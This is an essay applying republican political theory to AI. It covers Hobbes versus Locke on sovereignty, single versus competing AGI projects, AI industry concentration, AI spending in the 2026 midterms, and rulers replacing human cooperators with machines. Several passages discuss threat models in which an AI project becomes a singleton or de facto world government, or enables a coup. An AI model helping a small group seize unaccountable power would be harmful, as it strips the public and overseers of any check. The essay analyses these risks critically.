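Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* at the end of a civil war between a king and a Parliament that had each claimed a share of the power to govern England. He blamed the war on the belief that they could share it. If one body commands the army and another raises the taxes that pay for it, neither can govern when they disagree, and each has a reason to seize what the other holds. Hobbes therefore wanted one sovereign to hold all the essential powers. He preferred a king but allowed that an assembly could hold them.

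Hobbes also thought it impossible to limit a sovereign. Somebody has to decide whether the sovereign has broken the limit, and punish him if he has. Whoever can do that is the real sovereign, and has no limits either unless some higher power sets them. Hobbes admitted that subjects might suffer under unlimited power, but he thought their suffering would hardly compare with the miseries of civil war.

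The argument about limits depends on the premise that only a superior can limit a ruler. In the game with two groups, however, neither group is the ruler's superior, and each resists him because it expects the other to resist too. John Locke attacked the comparison of harms in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He wrote that people who accept an absolute ruler to escape their neighbours' violence are like people who guard against foxes but think it safe to be eaten by lions.

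History partly supports each side. Britain divided power between king and Parliament after 1689 and never had another civil war like that of the 1640s, though it did have Jacobite risings. The United States divided sovereignty between the states and the Union. In 1861 a quarrel over slavery became a war, partly because Americans disagreed about whether the states or the Union had the final say, and more than 600,000 soldiers died.

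In *The Federalist* 1, Alexander Hamilton called vigorous government "essential to the security of liberty" and warned that most of the men who had overturned republics began by flattering the people. In *The Federalist* 15, he used Gordon's view of ambition to argue against divided power. He said that people who hold power resent outside control, whether they lead a confederation or one of its members, so state politicians will evade a national congress and take over its work if they can. Weakening the central government may therefore only let the states encroach on it instead.

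*The Federalist* 70 defends having a single president. One person can act quickly and keep secrets, and Hamilton thought one person was also easier to watch. When several people share an office, each can blame the others, and the public cannot tell whom to punish. This is a clever reply to Gordon, because it means that concentrating power can help the public stay vigilant. The argument works only while the public can still remove the president, since a ruler who no longer faces elections has little reason to care who gets the blame.

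### Two governments that could not act

Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781 to 1789, the American Congress could declare war and borrow money but could not tax. It asked the states for funds, and they paid only part of what it asked. Any change to the Articles needed every state's consent, so Rhode Island could block a 5 per cent import duty in 1782, and New York defeated a later version. Congress also could not make the states follow the peace treaty's terms on debts owed to British merchants, and Britain cited this as a reason to keep its forts on American soil. When indebted farmers rebelled in Massachusetts in 1786, Congress failed to raise an army in time, and Boston merchants paid for the troops who put the rebellion down.

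Poland's government was weaker still. Any single member of its parliament could end a session and void everything it had passed, a right known as the liberum veto. Nobles valued this right as a protection against royal absolutism, but it also meant that a foreign government could paralyse Poland by bribing one deputy. In the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any laws. The nobles elected their kings but still feared that a king with a large army would use it against them, so Poland's army stayed small while its neighbours' armies grew. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria, all absolute monarchies, began dividing up the country. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, but Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 the three monarchies had taken all of Poland.

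A republican can reply that both countries suffered from a requirement of unanimity, which is a badly designed check. A deputy who could void a whole session's laws held concentrated power by the definition used here, because his decision affected millions and nobody could stop him. Under the US Constitution, by contrast, two-thirds of each house can override the president's veto. The Constitution also gave the national government the power to tax and raise an army, but divided control over both. The convention's delegates ignored Hamilton's request for a president who would serve for life, yet the new government could act. Madison wrote in *The Federalist* 51 that "you must first enable the government to control the governed", and then oblige it to control itself.

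This reply fits the American case better than the Polish one. Americans had an ocean between them and the great powers, and they replaced a failing constitution within eight years. Poland's reformers also found a remedy, but their neighbours did not give them time to use it.

### The fear of tyranny

The Polish nobles are an extreme example of people whose fear of a tyrant left them without a government that could protect them. The legal scholars Posner and Vermeule (2009) argue in *Tyrannophobia* that a similar fear dominates American politics, although the United States has never had a dictatorship or been likely to have one. They find it implausible that the fear prevented dictatorship and see better evidence for other explanations. They conclude that the fear is irrational and has blocked reforms the country needed.

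In a later book, *The Executive Unbound*, they argue that law does little to restrain presidents, but that politics and public opinion restrain them a great deal. According to Law & Liberty's review, they also think a wealthy and educated public makes truly unbounded power impossible. Vermeule has described the system they foresee as an elected presidency in which Congress and the courts complain but mostly defer.

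Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao's *Why Democracies Survive* supports the point about wealth, finding that affluent democracies remain very likely to endure if their wealth comes from industry rather than oil or minerals. However, AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy* reports that the United States closely resembles other eroding democracies, and that inequality predicts erosion better than wealth does. Both findings can hold because a democracy can erode for years without collapsing. In *The Value of "Tyrannophobia"*, Ginsburg (2022) replied to Brownlee and Miao that erosion is the main worry, and that some hand-wringing can be necessary to preserve democratic competition.

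Ginsburg's point damages Posner and Vermeule's argument because they credit public opinion with restraining presidents. If it does, that is because presidents expect people to punish abuses, and people who had stopped worrying about dictatorship would be less likely to punish them. The American record cannot show how much this fear has helped restrain presidents, since Americans have always had it. Posner and Vermeule's claim that the fear has drawbacks is stronger, as a country that treats every new power as a step towards tyranny will refuse some powers it needs.

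### The narrow corridor

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty needs both a strong state and a strong society. Borrowing Hobbes's title, they call a state too weak to keep order or protect rights an "absent Leviathan", and a state that society cannot restrain a "despotic Leviathan". Liberty survives in the corridor between the two. To stay there, a country needs its state and society to grow stronger together, as citizens demand more from government and then organise to control its new powers.

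*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives several reasons why the corridor is narrow. The state and the groups outside it both keep trying to expand their power. Hamilton thought something similar about the states and the Union. The right balance also differs between countries, so one country cannot simply copy another's institutions. New technology can also upset a balance that used to work.

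Bullock and colleagues expect such an upset from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs as well as highly skilled adults across a wide range of intellectual tasks. A government could use it to watch people cheaply and enforce every rule. Their example is Tesla's self-driving software, which learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police officers usually overlook this in people, but once the software made every instance visible, the US regulator had Tesla recall it in 2022. A state that enforced all its laws this strictly would be oppressive even if each law were reasonable. If officials also handed most decisions to a central AI system, very few people would control the government's work, and the state would be on the path to despotism.

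On the other path, individuals and private groups adopt AGI faster than governments do. They use it to hide money behind complicated financial structures, invent false identities, manipulate elections or organise insurgencies. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also produce more activity than officials can follow. The state would still exist but could no longer govern. Bullock and colleagues want governments to adopt AI under human oversight, and citizens to have better tools to protect their privacy.

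A country could have both problems at once if its agencies tracked ordinary people closely but could not stop criminals who had better AI. Acemoglu and Robinson call states that are both despotic and weak "Paper Leviathans". Nobody has measured where the corridor's edges are, so the theory is more useful for spotting the two dangers than for deciding how much power a particular government should have.

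### The safety argument for a single AI project

Some writers on AI go further and argue for something closer to Hobbes's sovereign. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, supplied the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought a good singleton could stop arms races that many independent states could not. He also thought it was a mistake to assume that a singleton would tend to expand its powers as human bureaucracies do.

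In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn inventions that were useful or had mixed effects, but one day it might draw one that lets almost anyone cause mass destruction. If people could have made nuclear bombs from household materials, civilisation would probably not have survived without extremely intrusive policing.

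On this view, each additional project that builds very powerful AI adds to the risk that someone produces a system nobody can control. If ten projects each have an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 18 per cent. The same calculation was a reason to restrain each of ten successive rulers, and here it is a reason to have fewer developers. But 18 per cent is too high if the projects use similar methods, because they would then tend to succeed or fail together. Having fewer developers also might not reduce the number of powerful systems, since a single project could build ten.

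In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading American companies would merge their work under the US government. He thought a startup could not run the country's most important defence project or protect it from foreign spies. In March 2026, Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that building AGI might have been better as a government project.

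Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a more careful case for a temporary monopoly in *An international project to develop AGI*. A coalition of democracies would run the project, with the United States holding 52 per cent of the votes. The main argument concerns an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. A developer with no rivals could slow down during that period, and even a pause of a few months might be hugely valuable for safety work. It could also ban especially dangerous uses and more easily protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy the model. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states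 from stealing weights.

Another argument is that power may become concentrated whatever anyone prefers. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that whoever runs the first AGI project will decide whom its systems obey. After a large enough intelligence explosion, that project could be so far ahead that it became the world's government in practice. A company's board has no experience of governing, so a group of democratic governments would be a safer owner. This conclusion depends on an intelligence explosion that is fast, sustained and confined to one project, and Forethought presents it as one consideration among many.

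The person who proposed the international project has since become more hesitant about it, partly because a muted intelligence explosion now seems more likely, and partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems safe. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which calls for a fast national effort, concedes that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this".

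### What the race does to the winner

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines these claimed benefits. Merging the Western projects would reduce racing between them, but China might respond by merging and speeding up its own. A single project might be more secure because there would be fewer systems to defend, but it would also be a more tempting target. The most predictable effect is that power would become more concentrated. No rival firm would have the expertise to expose misconduct, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. The government could build checks into the project, but the project might later abandon them, whereas a company with competitors has to keep serving its customers to survive. Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, though it calls this very uncertain.

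Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a more direct attack in *The Manhattan Trap*, named after the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. Those who want the United States to race China assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally. Katzke and Futerman grant these assumptions but argue that they make the race self-defeating.

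Advocates of winning the AI race usually want to protect liberal democracy, but a system that could overpower China's armed forces could also overpower anyone inside the United States. It would make a coup far easier for the company, project leader or security agency that controlled it. A race makes this worse because the project has to work fast and in secret, without public debate. Katzke and Futerman think such a system would have to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should, and that a hurried project may never work out how to build one that does. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill of the few people in charge.

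The contest could also cause the disasters that centralisation is supposed to prevent. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack data centres before the project succeeds. If it can steal the research instead, it may leave the project alone, but then the winner loses its lead. A decisive advantage would also probably require AI to improve very quickly, which would give its developers less time to learn to control it.

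Katzke and Futerman therefore compare the situation to a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does. To adapt their example, suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and a state that holds back alone gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice for any state that thinks the other is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same. Even imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence. But a government that believes winning alone is worth 12 will race even against a rival it trusts completely, so the argument works only on leaders who take the dangers of winning seriously.

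Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the United States and China have to race to superintelligence. They see little public evidence that China is racing, and warn that American talk of a race could provoke one. Aschenbrenner had argued that a large lead would let the United States use some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this would work only if the US government cared about safety and China neither attacked first nor refused the terms it was offered. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage.

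These objections are strong against a national race but weaker against a project that the main powers agree to run together, since nobody would have to win a race. Such a project would still leave very few people in control, and countries outside it might see it as a threat.

### Which danger is larger, and which can be undone

People usually argue for centralising power to prevent a catastrophe and against it to prevent a tyranny. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* finds a similar division in debates about national security law, where many people assume that only security failures can be catastrophic, although the loss of democracy can be too.

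Comparing a single AI project with competing ones requires estimates of both the risk of catastrophe and the risk of dictatorship. Suppose, with invented numbers, that competing projects carry a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe that kills most people, and that a single project would cut this to 6 per cent but add a 5 per cent risk of permanent dictatorship. The single project is the better choice only if the dictatorship would be less than 80 per cent as bad as the catastrophe. Advocates of a single project have to show that the reduction is real and would survive other countries' reactions, while critics have to show either that regulators could make several competing projects safe enough or that the added risk of tyranny is too large to accept. In its study of a single Western project, Forethought put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, and acknowledged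 that a higher figure could reverse its conclusion.

Hobbes could treat tyranny as the lesser evil partly because kings die and their successors may be better. Bostrom gives reasons to think a bad singleton would be harder to outlast. A badly governed country can lose a war, lose its people to emigration or learn from more successful neighbours. A bad singleton would have no neighbours and, with good enough surveillance, might last forever. Advocates of a temporary monopoly therefore have to show that it would end. Forethought's draft treaty calls for a permanent settlement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. But temporary powers tend to persist when the holder starts out strong and the public cannot resist. A project with a monopoly on AGI could fit that description better than any Roman dictator did.

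The critics' argument from reversibility also holds only if nothing irreversible happens while a country's AI projects are separate. Critics point out that a country with several projects can still merge them later, whereas one that has merged them may be able to separate them only if the people in charge agree. But if one of the competing projects lets a thief copy a model that can design weapons, a later merger won't get the copies back.

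## Whether private wealth behaves like public power

Keeping a country's AI projects separate leaves companies in control of most of them. Gordon wrote mainly about magistrates, who can tax people, jail them and send soldiers against them. A company has no such powers of its own, so his premises may not apply to it. They would apply if a company could turn wealth into political influence and then use that influence to protect its wealth.

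### From landlords to industrial kings

James Harrington, an English republican, argued in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656) that government follows property. Rulers need an army, soldiers have to eat, and in a farming country the food belongs to whoever owns the land. If one man owns about three-quarters of the land, he will rule as an absolute monarch. If the nobles own that much, they will share power with a king, and if ordinary people own most of it, the country will become a republic. Harrington thought the English monarchy had fallen because commoners had gradually bought up the nobles' estates. He proposed a law to stop anyone from building up an estate that yielded more than £2,000 a year. Money worried him less than land, except in trading cities such as Genoa, where he thought it could have the same effect.

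Americans later applied this reasoning to corporations. In an 1816 letter quoted in The New Republic's *The Founders’ Warnings About Excess Wealth Have Come Appallingly True*, Thomas Jefferson hoped to crush the "aristocracy of our monied corporations", which he accused of already defying the law. Senator John Sherman made the comparison with monarchy explicit in 1890 while defending a bill against industrial monopolies. He said that a people unwilling to accept a political king "should not endure a king over the production, transportation, and sale" of life's necessities. Sherman complained about prices, but he also objected to the power itself, which he called a kingly prerogative.

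Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, but for its first decade the law did little to restrain large companies. In 1895 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a company that controlled about 98 per cent of American sugar refining, though judges did use it against striking railway workers. It began to restrain the largest companies only when Theodore Roosevelt and his successors wanted to enforce it.

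The future Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis argued in *Other People's Money* (1914) that control can be more concentrated than ownership. Congressional investigators had found that men from J. P. Morgan and a few allied banks held 341 directorships in 112 companies. Most of the money they controlled belonged to depositors and investors. In 1915 he told a federal commission that better pay alone would not end workers' unrest, because they would still have no say under an employer too strong for them to resist, which is also the republican objection to a kindly master.

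In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales described a "Medici vicious circle", named after the Florentine bankers who used money to gain political power and political power to protect their money. He thought the largest modern corporations lacked only the power to wage war and detain people. He also thought that whether the circle forms depends on conditions outside the market, such as campaign finance rules, the press and the independence of the courts. A country can break the circle by making money less useful in politics or political favours less useful in business.

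### Why a company is not a king

Companies rarely have armies, which limits how far private wealth can act like public power. The East India Company was an exception. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000 men, and it taxed and governed much of India. But it held its privileges under charters from the British state, and Parliament ended its rule of India in 1858. A government with its own army can usually overrule even a very powerful company, provided it does not depend on that company. A government whose army ran on a company's AI might hesitate to overrule it.

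Customers can also leave a company much more easily than subjects can leave a country. The risk of losing them restrains a company as long as they have somewhere else to go, but it protects people who are not customers less. A worker whose employer replaces her with an AI system can't protect herself by cancelling a subscription, and neither can someone living next to a data centre.

Joseph Schumpeter gave a reason to expect that customers will eventually have an alternative to a dominant firm. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he argued that the most important competition comes from new products and methods, which can destroy an established firm rather than just reduce its profits, a process he called creative destruction. Even a monopolist has to keep improving, because an unexpected rival could appear. Schumpeter also thought that large firms' profits paid for much of the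 innovation.

Standard Oil's history supports him up to a point. The company refined about 90 per cent of American oil around 1880, but its share had fallen to roughly two-thirds by 1911, partly because other companies had opened new oil fields. Competition had weakened the company over three decades, but it was still dominant when the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911.

Creative destruction limits how long any one firm dominates, but does little to limit the firm's power in the meantime. It also requires that newcomers be able to enter the market, and an established firm can buy them or persuade the government to pass rules that only large companies can afford to follow. AI might add another obstacle, because the leading company could own the system that invents the next technology.

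### How concentrated the AI industry is

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch puts Meta's share at about a tenth, so by its estimates Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold somewhat less than the two-thirds that Stead and Hobbs report.

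Owning chips is different from using them, as Brandeis would have expected. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimates are uncertain enough that Google DeepMind may have been first. So at least five developers used computing power on a similar scale, and the largest of the five used about three times as much as the smallest.

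According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), these five together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. They also depend on one another. Anthropic rents chips from Google and agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for data centre capacity from xAI, and both companies compete with it. Owners who can refuse to renew a lease have some control over the developers who rent from them, so this arrangement checks the developers but adds to the power of the companies that own the hardware.

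The balance could change quickly. In one of Epoch's illustrations, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and their combined total grows a third faster each year than the world's. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five.

Revenue is already more concentrated, at least among start-ups. The 89% figure in The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* comes from a survey of 34 companies. The survey left out Google and Microsoft, as Hwang notes in DigitalToday, so Anthropic and OpenAI's share of the whole industry must be smaller. Their combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI (2026). But Anthropic recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year,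 according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Other evidence favours Schumpeter. On Epoch AI's general index of capability, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. They are further behind in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, while Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a British government estimate of four to seven. Chinese companies own only just over 5 per cent of the leading chips' computing power, yet Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If a large stock of chips were enough to keep rivals away, these gaps should be wider.

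AI prices have also fallen very fast. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of a token, the small unit of text by which developers charge for their models, has dropped about 600-fold since 2020. According to Epoch AI, the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. IMD, a Swiss business school, credits competition, much of it from Chinese open-weight models. Customers can run these models on their own hardware, so no seller can charge much for the same capabilities.

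Falling prices are good evidence of competition over older capabilities, but weaker evidence that nobody is gaining control. Kerosene became much cheaper while Standard Oil dominated refining. In AI, the price of renting chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026 even as the price of a given level of performance fell, which suggests that computing power is the scarce resource. A four-month gap also matters more when models improve faster, because the leader gets further ahead in that time. For now the industry looks like a few strong rivals with imitators close behind. No developer is yet the kind of king Sherman described, but developers have few suppliers of chips and data centres.

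### Carvalho's AI black hole

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes how human-level AI could change this. He calls the outcome a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but would be terrible if it occurred. Unlike earlier machines, AI can replace nearly every kind of mental work, and a company can supply it worldwide from a few locations. The leading AI companies would therefore control much of the world's "cognitive labor force", which other businesses need to operate.

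In the process Carvalho describes, governments first give AI companies a separate set of laws with fewer restrictions, because they want economic growth and fear falling behind other countries. This advantage helps the companies buy firms in other industries, such as energy and logistics, until an "AI black hole" has absorbed a large part of the world economy. AI also matters for national security, so the companies become partners of the state and part of its security apparatus. They could then punish a disfavoured firm or a whole country by denying it essential software, which for a country would work much like a national strike.

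The objection that companies lack armies does not defeat this account, because the companies in it work with a government that has one. The account also reverses the usual picture of regulation, since the government helps create the power it may later be unable to control. Its weak point, which Carvalho acknowledges, is that the process requires a "moat", something that stops competitors from catching up cheaply. If open-weight models stay four months behind, an AI company that raised its prices or cut off a customer would lose business to them and have little extra profit to spend on acquisitions.

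Carvalho also considers dangers that don't require a moat. Workers could lose their bargaining power, and people who compete with AI might stop investing in difficult skills, which would make them even easier to replace. Total output might then shrink, contrary to the usual expectation that human-level AI would make the economy boom.

Carvalho wants competition policy to focus less on consumers' welfare and more on limiting any company's control over the economy. This would be a return to Sherman's complaint about kings. The change would matter in practice because an AI company that kept cutting its prices would look harmless under a standard based mainly on what consumers pay.

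### How a growth advantage compounds

A lasting difference in growth could leave one company or country with nearly all of world output. Suppose, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that it produces 2 per cent of world output and grows 50 per cent a year, while everyone else grows 5 per cent. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 2 to 98 and rises by a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.05, or about 1.43, each year. It would produce half of world output after about 11 years and 99 per cent after about 24.

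Everyone else gets richer throughout. After 24 years they produce more than three times as much as they did at the start, but that is only 1 per cent of the total. A person could therefore be better off every year and still end up in a world where one actor owns nearly everything.

The result depends much more on some assumptions than on others:

| Change to the example | Years to reach half | Years to reach 99 per cent |
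|---|---|---|
| No change | 11 | 24 |
| The actor starts with 1 per cent | 13 | 26 |
| Everyone else grows 30 per cent a year | 27 | 59 |
| The actor grows 15 per cent a year | 43 | 93 |
| After five years, the actor grows only as fast as everyone else | Never; it stays at 11 per cent | Never |

Halving the actor's starting share delays the result by only two years. The example depends mainly on the actor growing much faster than everyone else for a long time. If competitors can copy its technology, they will grow faster too, and the gap will close. Judging by the open-weight figures, this seems to be happening now, although copying a model does not give anyone the data centres to run it on a large scale.

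The growth itself may also be impossible. In 24 years the actor's output would rise about 17,000-fold, and world output about 340-fold. In the first 11 years world output would only have to rise to about 3.4 times its present level, but even that would require average growth of nearly 12 per cent a year.

The example also measures output by value. When a company produces far more of something, the price usually falls, as the price of tokens has. A company that sold 50 per cent more AI each year at half the previous price would lose revenue. For the example to hold, the actor would also have to remain a single actor and keep what it produced, but it would have to pay for energy, land and chips, and a government could tax it. Carvalho's black hole partly describes how an actor could escape these limits, by buying its suppliers and winning favourable laws.

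OpenAI and Anthropic together are far below the example's starting point. Their combined annualised revenue in August was about 0.1 per cent of world output, and revenue overstates a company's contribution to output because it includes what the company pays suppliers. Their revenue has grown much faster than 50 per cent a year, but only for a few years and from a small base.

### What AI money bought in the 2026 midterms

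Zingales's circle can form only if companies can turn money into political power. The US midterm elections of November 2026 are a useful test because rich donors openly spent large amounts on AI policy. They spent it mostly through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The industry's main group, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) describes the main goals as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who promote them. Congress had already declined to block such rules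 in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026).

A rival network called Public First supported stricter regulation. One of its main funders was Anthropic, which gave $40 million to an affiliated non-profit in 2026, as The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports. Anthropic has also given that side money on condition that it not go towards elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The post-election figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compare the two networks:

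| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Other counts are lower. ynet, citing Politico, reports that all groups favouring regulation spent $44.4 million and those allied with the industry spent $27.9 million. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) puts spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million by mid-October. The counts cover different groups and dates, and Public First's total is self-reported, but the side favouring regulation spent more in each comparison.

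Leading the Future's success rate is misleading, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. In South Carolina, Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Public First took more risks and helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws.

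The industry's clearest victory was in a New York primary in June, where it helped defeat Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law. It gained little from this. The winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Anger among OpenAI's staff also led Brockman to withdraw a second donation of $25 million. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor but came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

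Richer donors did not do much better. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely.

None of this proves that voters punished the industry. Hashim judged that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim, Irwin and Ford cite a poll in which less than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites another in which 56 per cent called them a crucial or major factor. Both can be true, because an issue can matter to voters without being their top one. Democrats would probably have won easily without the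 AI debate, so the election results don't show how much either side's money achieved.

Election results also don't show when politicians stay silent out of fear. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gave money to candidates open to regulation, told Curi that he got involved because of this danger. He had seen the cryptocurrency industry gain outsized influence over most candidates in 2024 and didn't want AI companies to do the same. His response is an example of vigilance, but it required substantial wealth.

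The industry's spending met resistance partly because other AI funders opposed it. NDTV Profit describes both networks as promoters of AI, funded largely by the technology industry. Their rivalry resembles Madison's plan to set ambition against ambition, but no constitution guarantees it. If the leading developers agreed on a policy that harmed everyone else, the public could not count on one of them to pay for the opposition.

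They could also afford to spend much more. Leading the Future's $54 million equaled about four and a half hours of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at their August rate. Spending more might have made the industry even less popular in 2026, when AI was already a prominent issue, but it could be more effective at influencing a technical rule that few voters notice.

An industry may be able to protect its position without winning many elections, because a few well-placed allies can block or weaken a federal law. A bill has to pass both houses and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can still veto it. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects that Congress is now much less likely to override state AI laws, but also that many new federal proposals may not pass before the 2028 elections. The divisions of power that republicans designed to restrain the government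 can also protect a company from regulation.

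## What changes when rulers no longer need many people

Governments and companies can do very little without people to carry out their decisions. A king needs soldiers, tax collectors and farmers, and a company needs engineers and clerks. Any of these people can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out badly. Republican writers rarely listed this dependence among the checks on power, probably because no ruler had ever escaped it. AI might allow rulers to escape it by doing the work these people do.

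### La Boétie and Hume

Around 1550 a young French law student, Étienne de La Boétie, asked why whole nations obey a single tyrant. In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* he pointed out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and that his subjects provide all the others he uses to spy on them and beat them. He argued that they could free themselves without fighting, just by withdrawing their support, and that the tyrant would then collapse like a great statue that has lost its base.

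La Boétie thought people kept obeying partly out of habit and partly because many of them gained from the tyranny. In his account, five or six men have influence with the tyrant, six hundred depend on those few, and six thousand depend on the six hundred. Gordon's "creatures", who owe their positions to a patron, form a similar chain. The chain strengthens the ruler, but it also gives thousands of people a chance to fail him.

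David Hume took a similar view in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), arguing that the governed are always stronger than their governors, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". Fear alone would not be enough, since one man's strength is small and people fear a tyrant only because they expect others to obey him. Hume granted that a Roman emperor might drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but thought the emperor had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Nero had learned that his soldiers would carry out any order, yet in AD 68 his guards abandoned him and he killed himself.

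Technology affects how many people a ruler has to persuade. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give an ancient example in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays on AI and economic power. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of warriors in chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron was more plentiful, and once smiths learned to work it, rulers could arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry then replaced the chariot elite, power became less centralised and economic inequality fell. Weapons that need no soldiers could have the opposite effect.

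### Who removes dictators

Dictators usually lose power to the people closest to them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik looked at authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders, such as ministers, generals and party colleagues, removed 205, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 leaders stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

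These categories understate the importance of ordinary people. Svolik describes how the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally of about 100,000 people in December 1989 to condemn a riot, and the crowd turned on him. He ordered his forces to disperse it, but protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days he was under arrest. His fall was a popular uprising, but it succeeded because soldiers stopped obeying. In other cases, a crowd gives generals an excuse to remove the ruler, and the result looks like a coup.

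Svolik also argues that insiders restrain a dictator between coups. A dictator and his allies have no court to enforce their bargain, so only the allies' threat to remove him stops him from taking their share of power. If he gets away with this several times, he may become too strong for them to threaten. Stalin did, but Svolik expects few dictators to get that far. Those who do tend to stay in power until a foreign army, an uprising or a natural death removes them. A dictator who could replace his allies with machines might reach that position much more easily.

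Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied refusal on a larger scale in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government or end an occupation. About 53 per cent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan credit the difference largely to the greater number of people who join peaceful campaigns. They argue that soldiers and officials are more reluctant to attack a large and varied crowd because it is more likely to include their friends and relatives.

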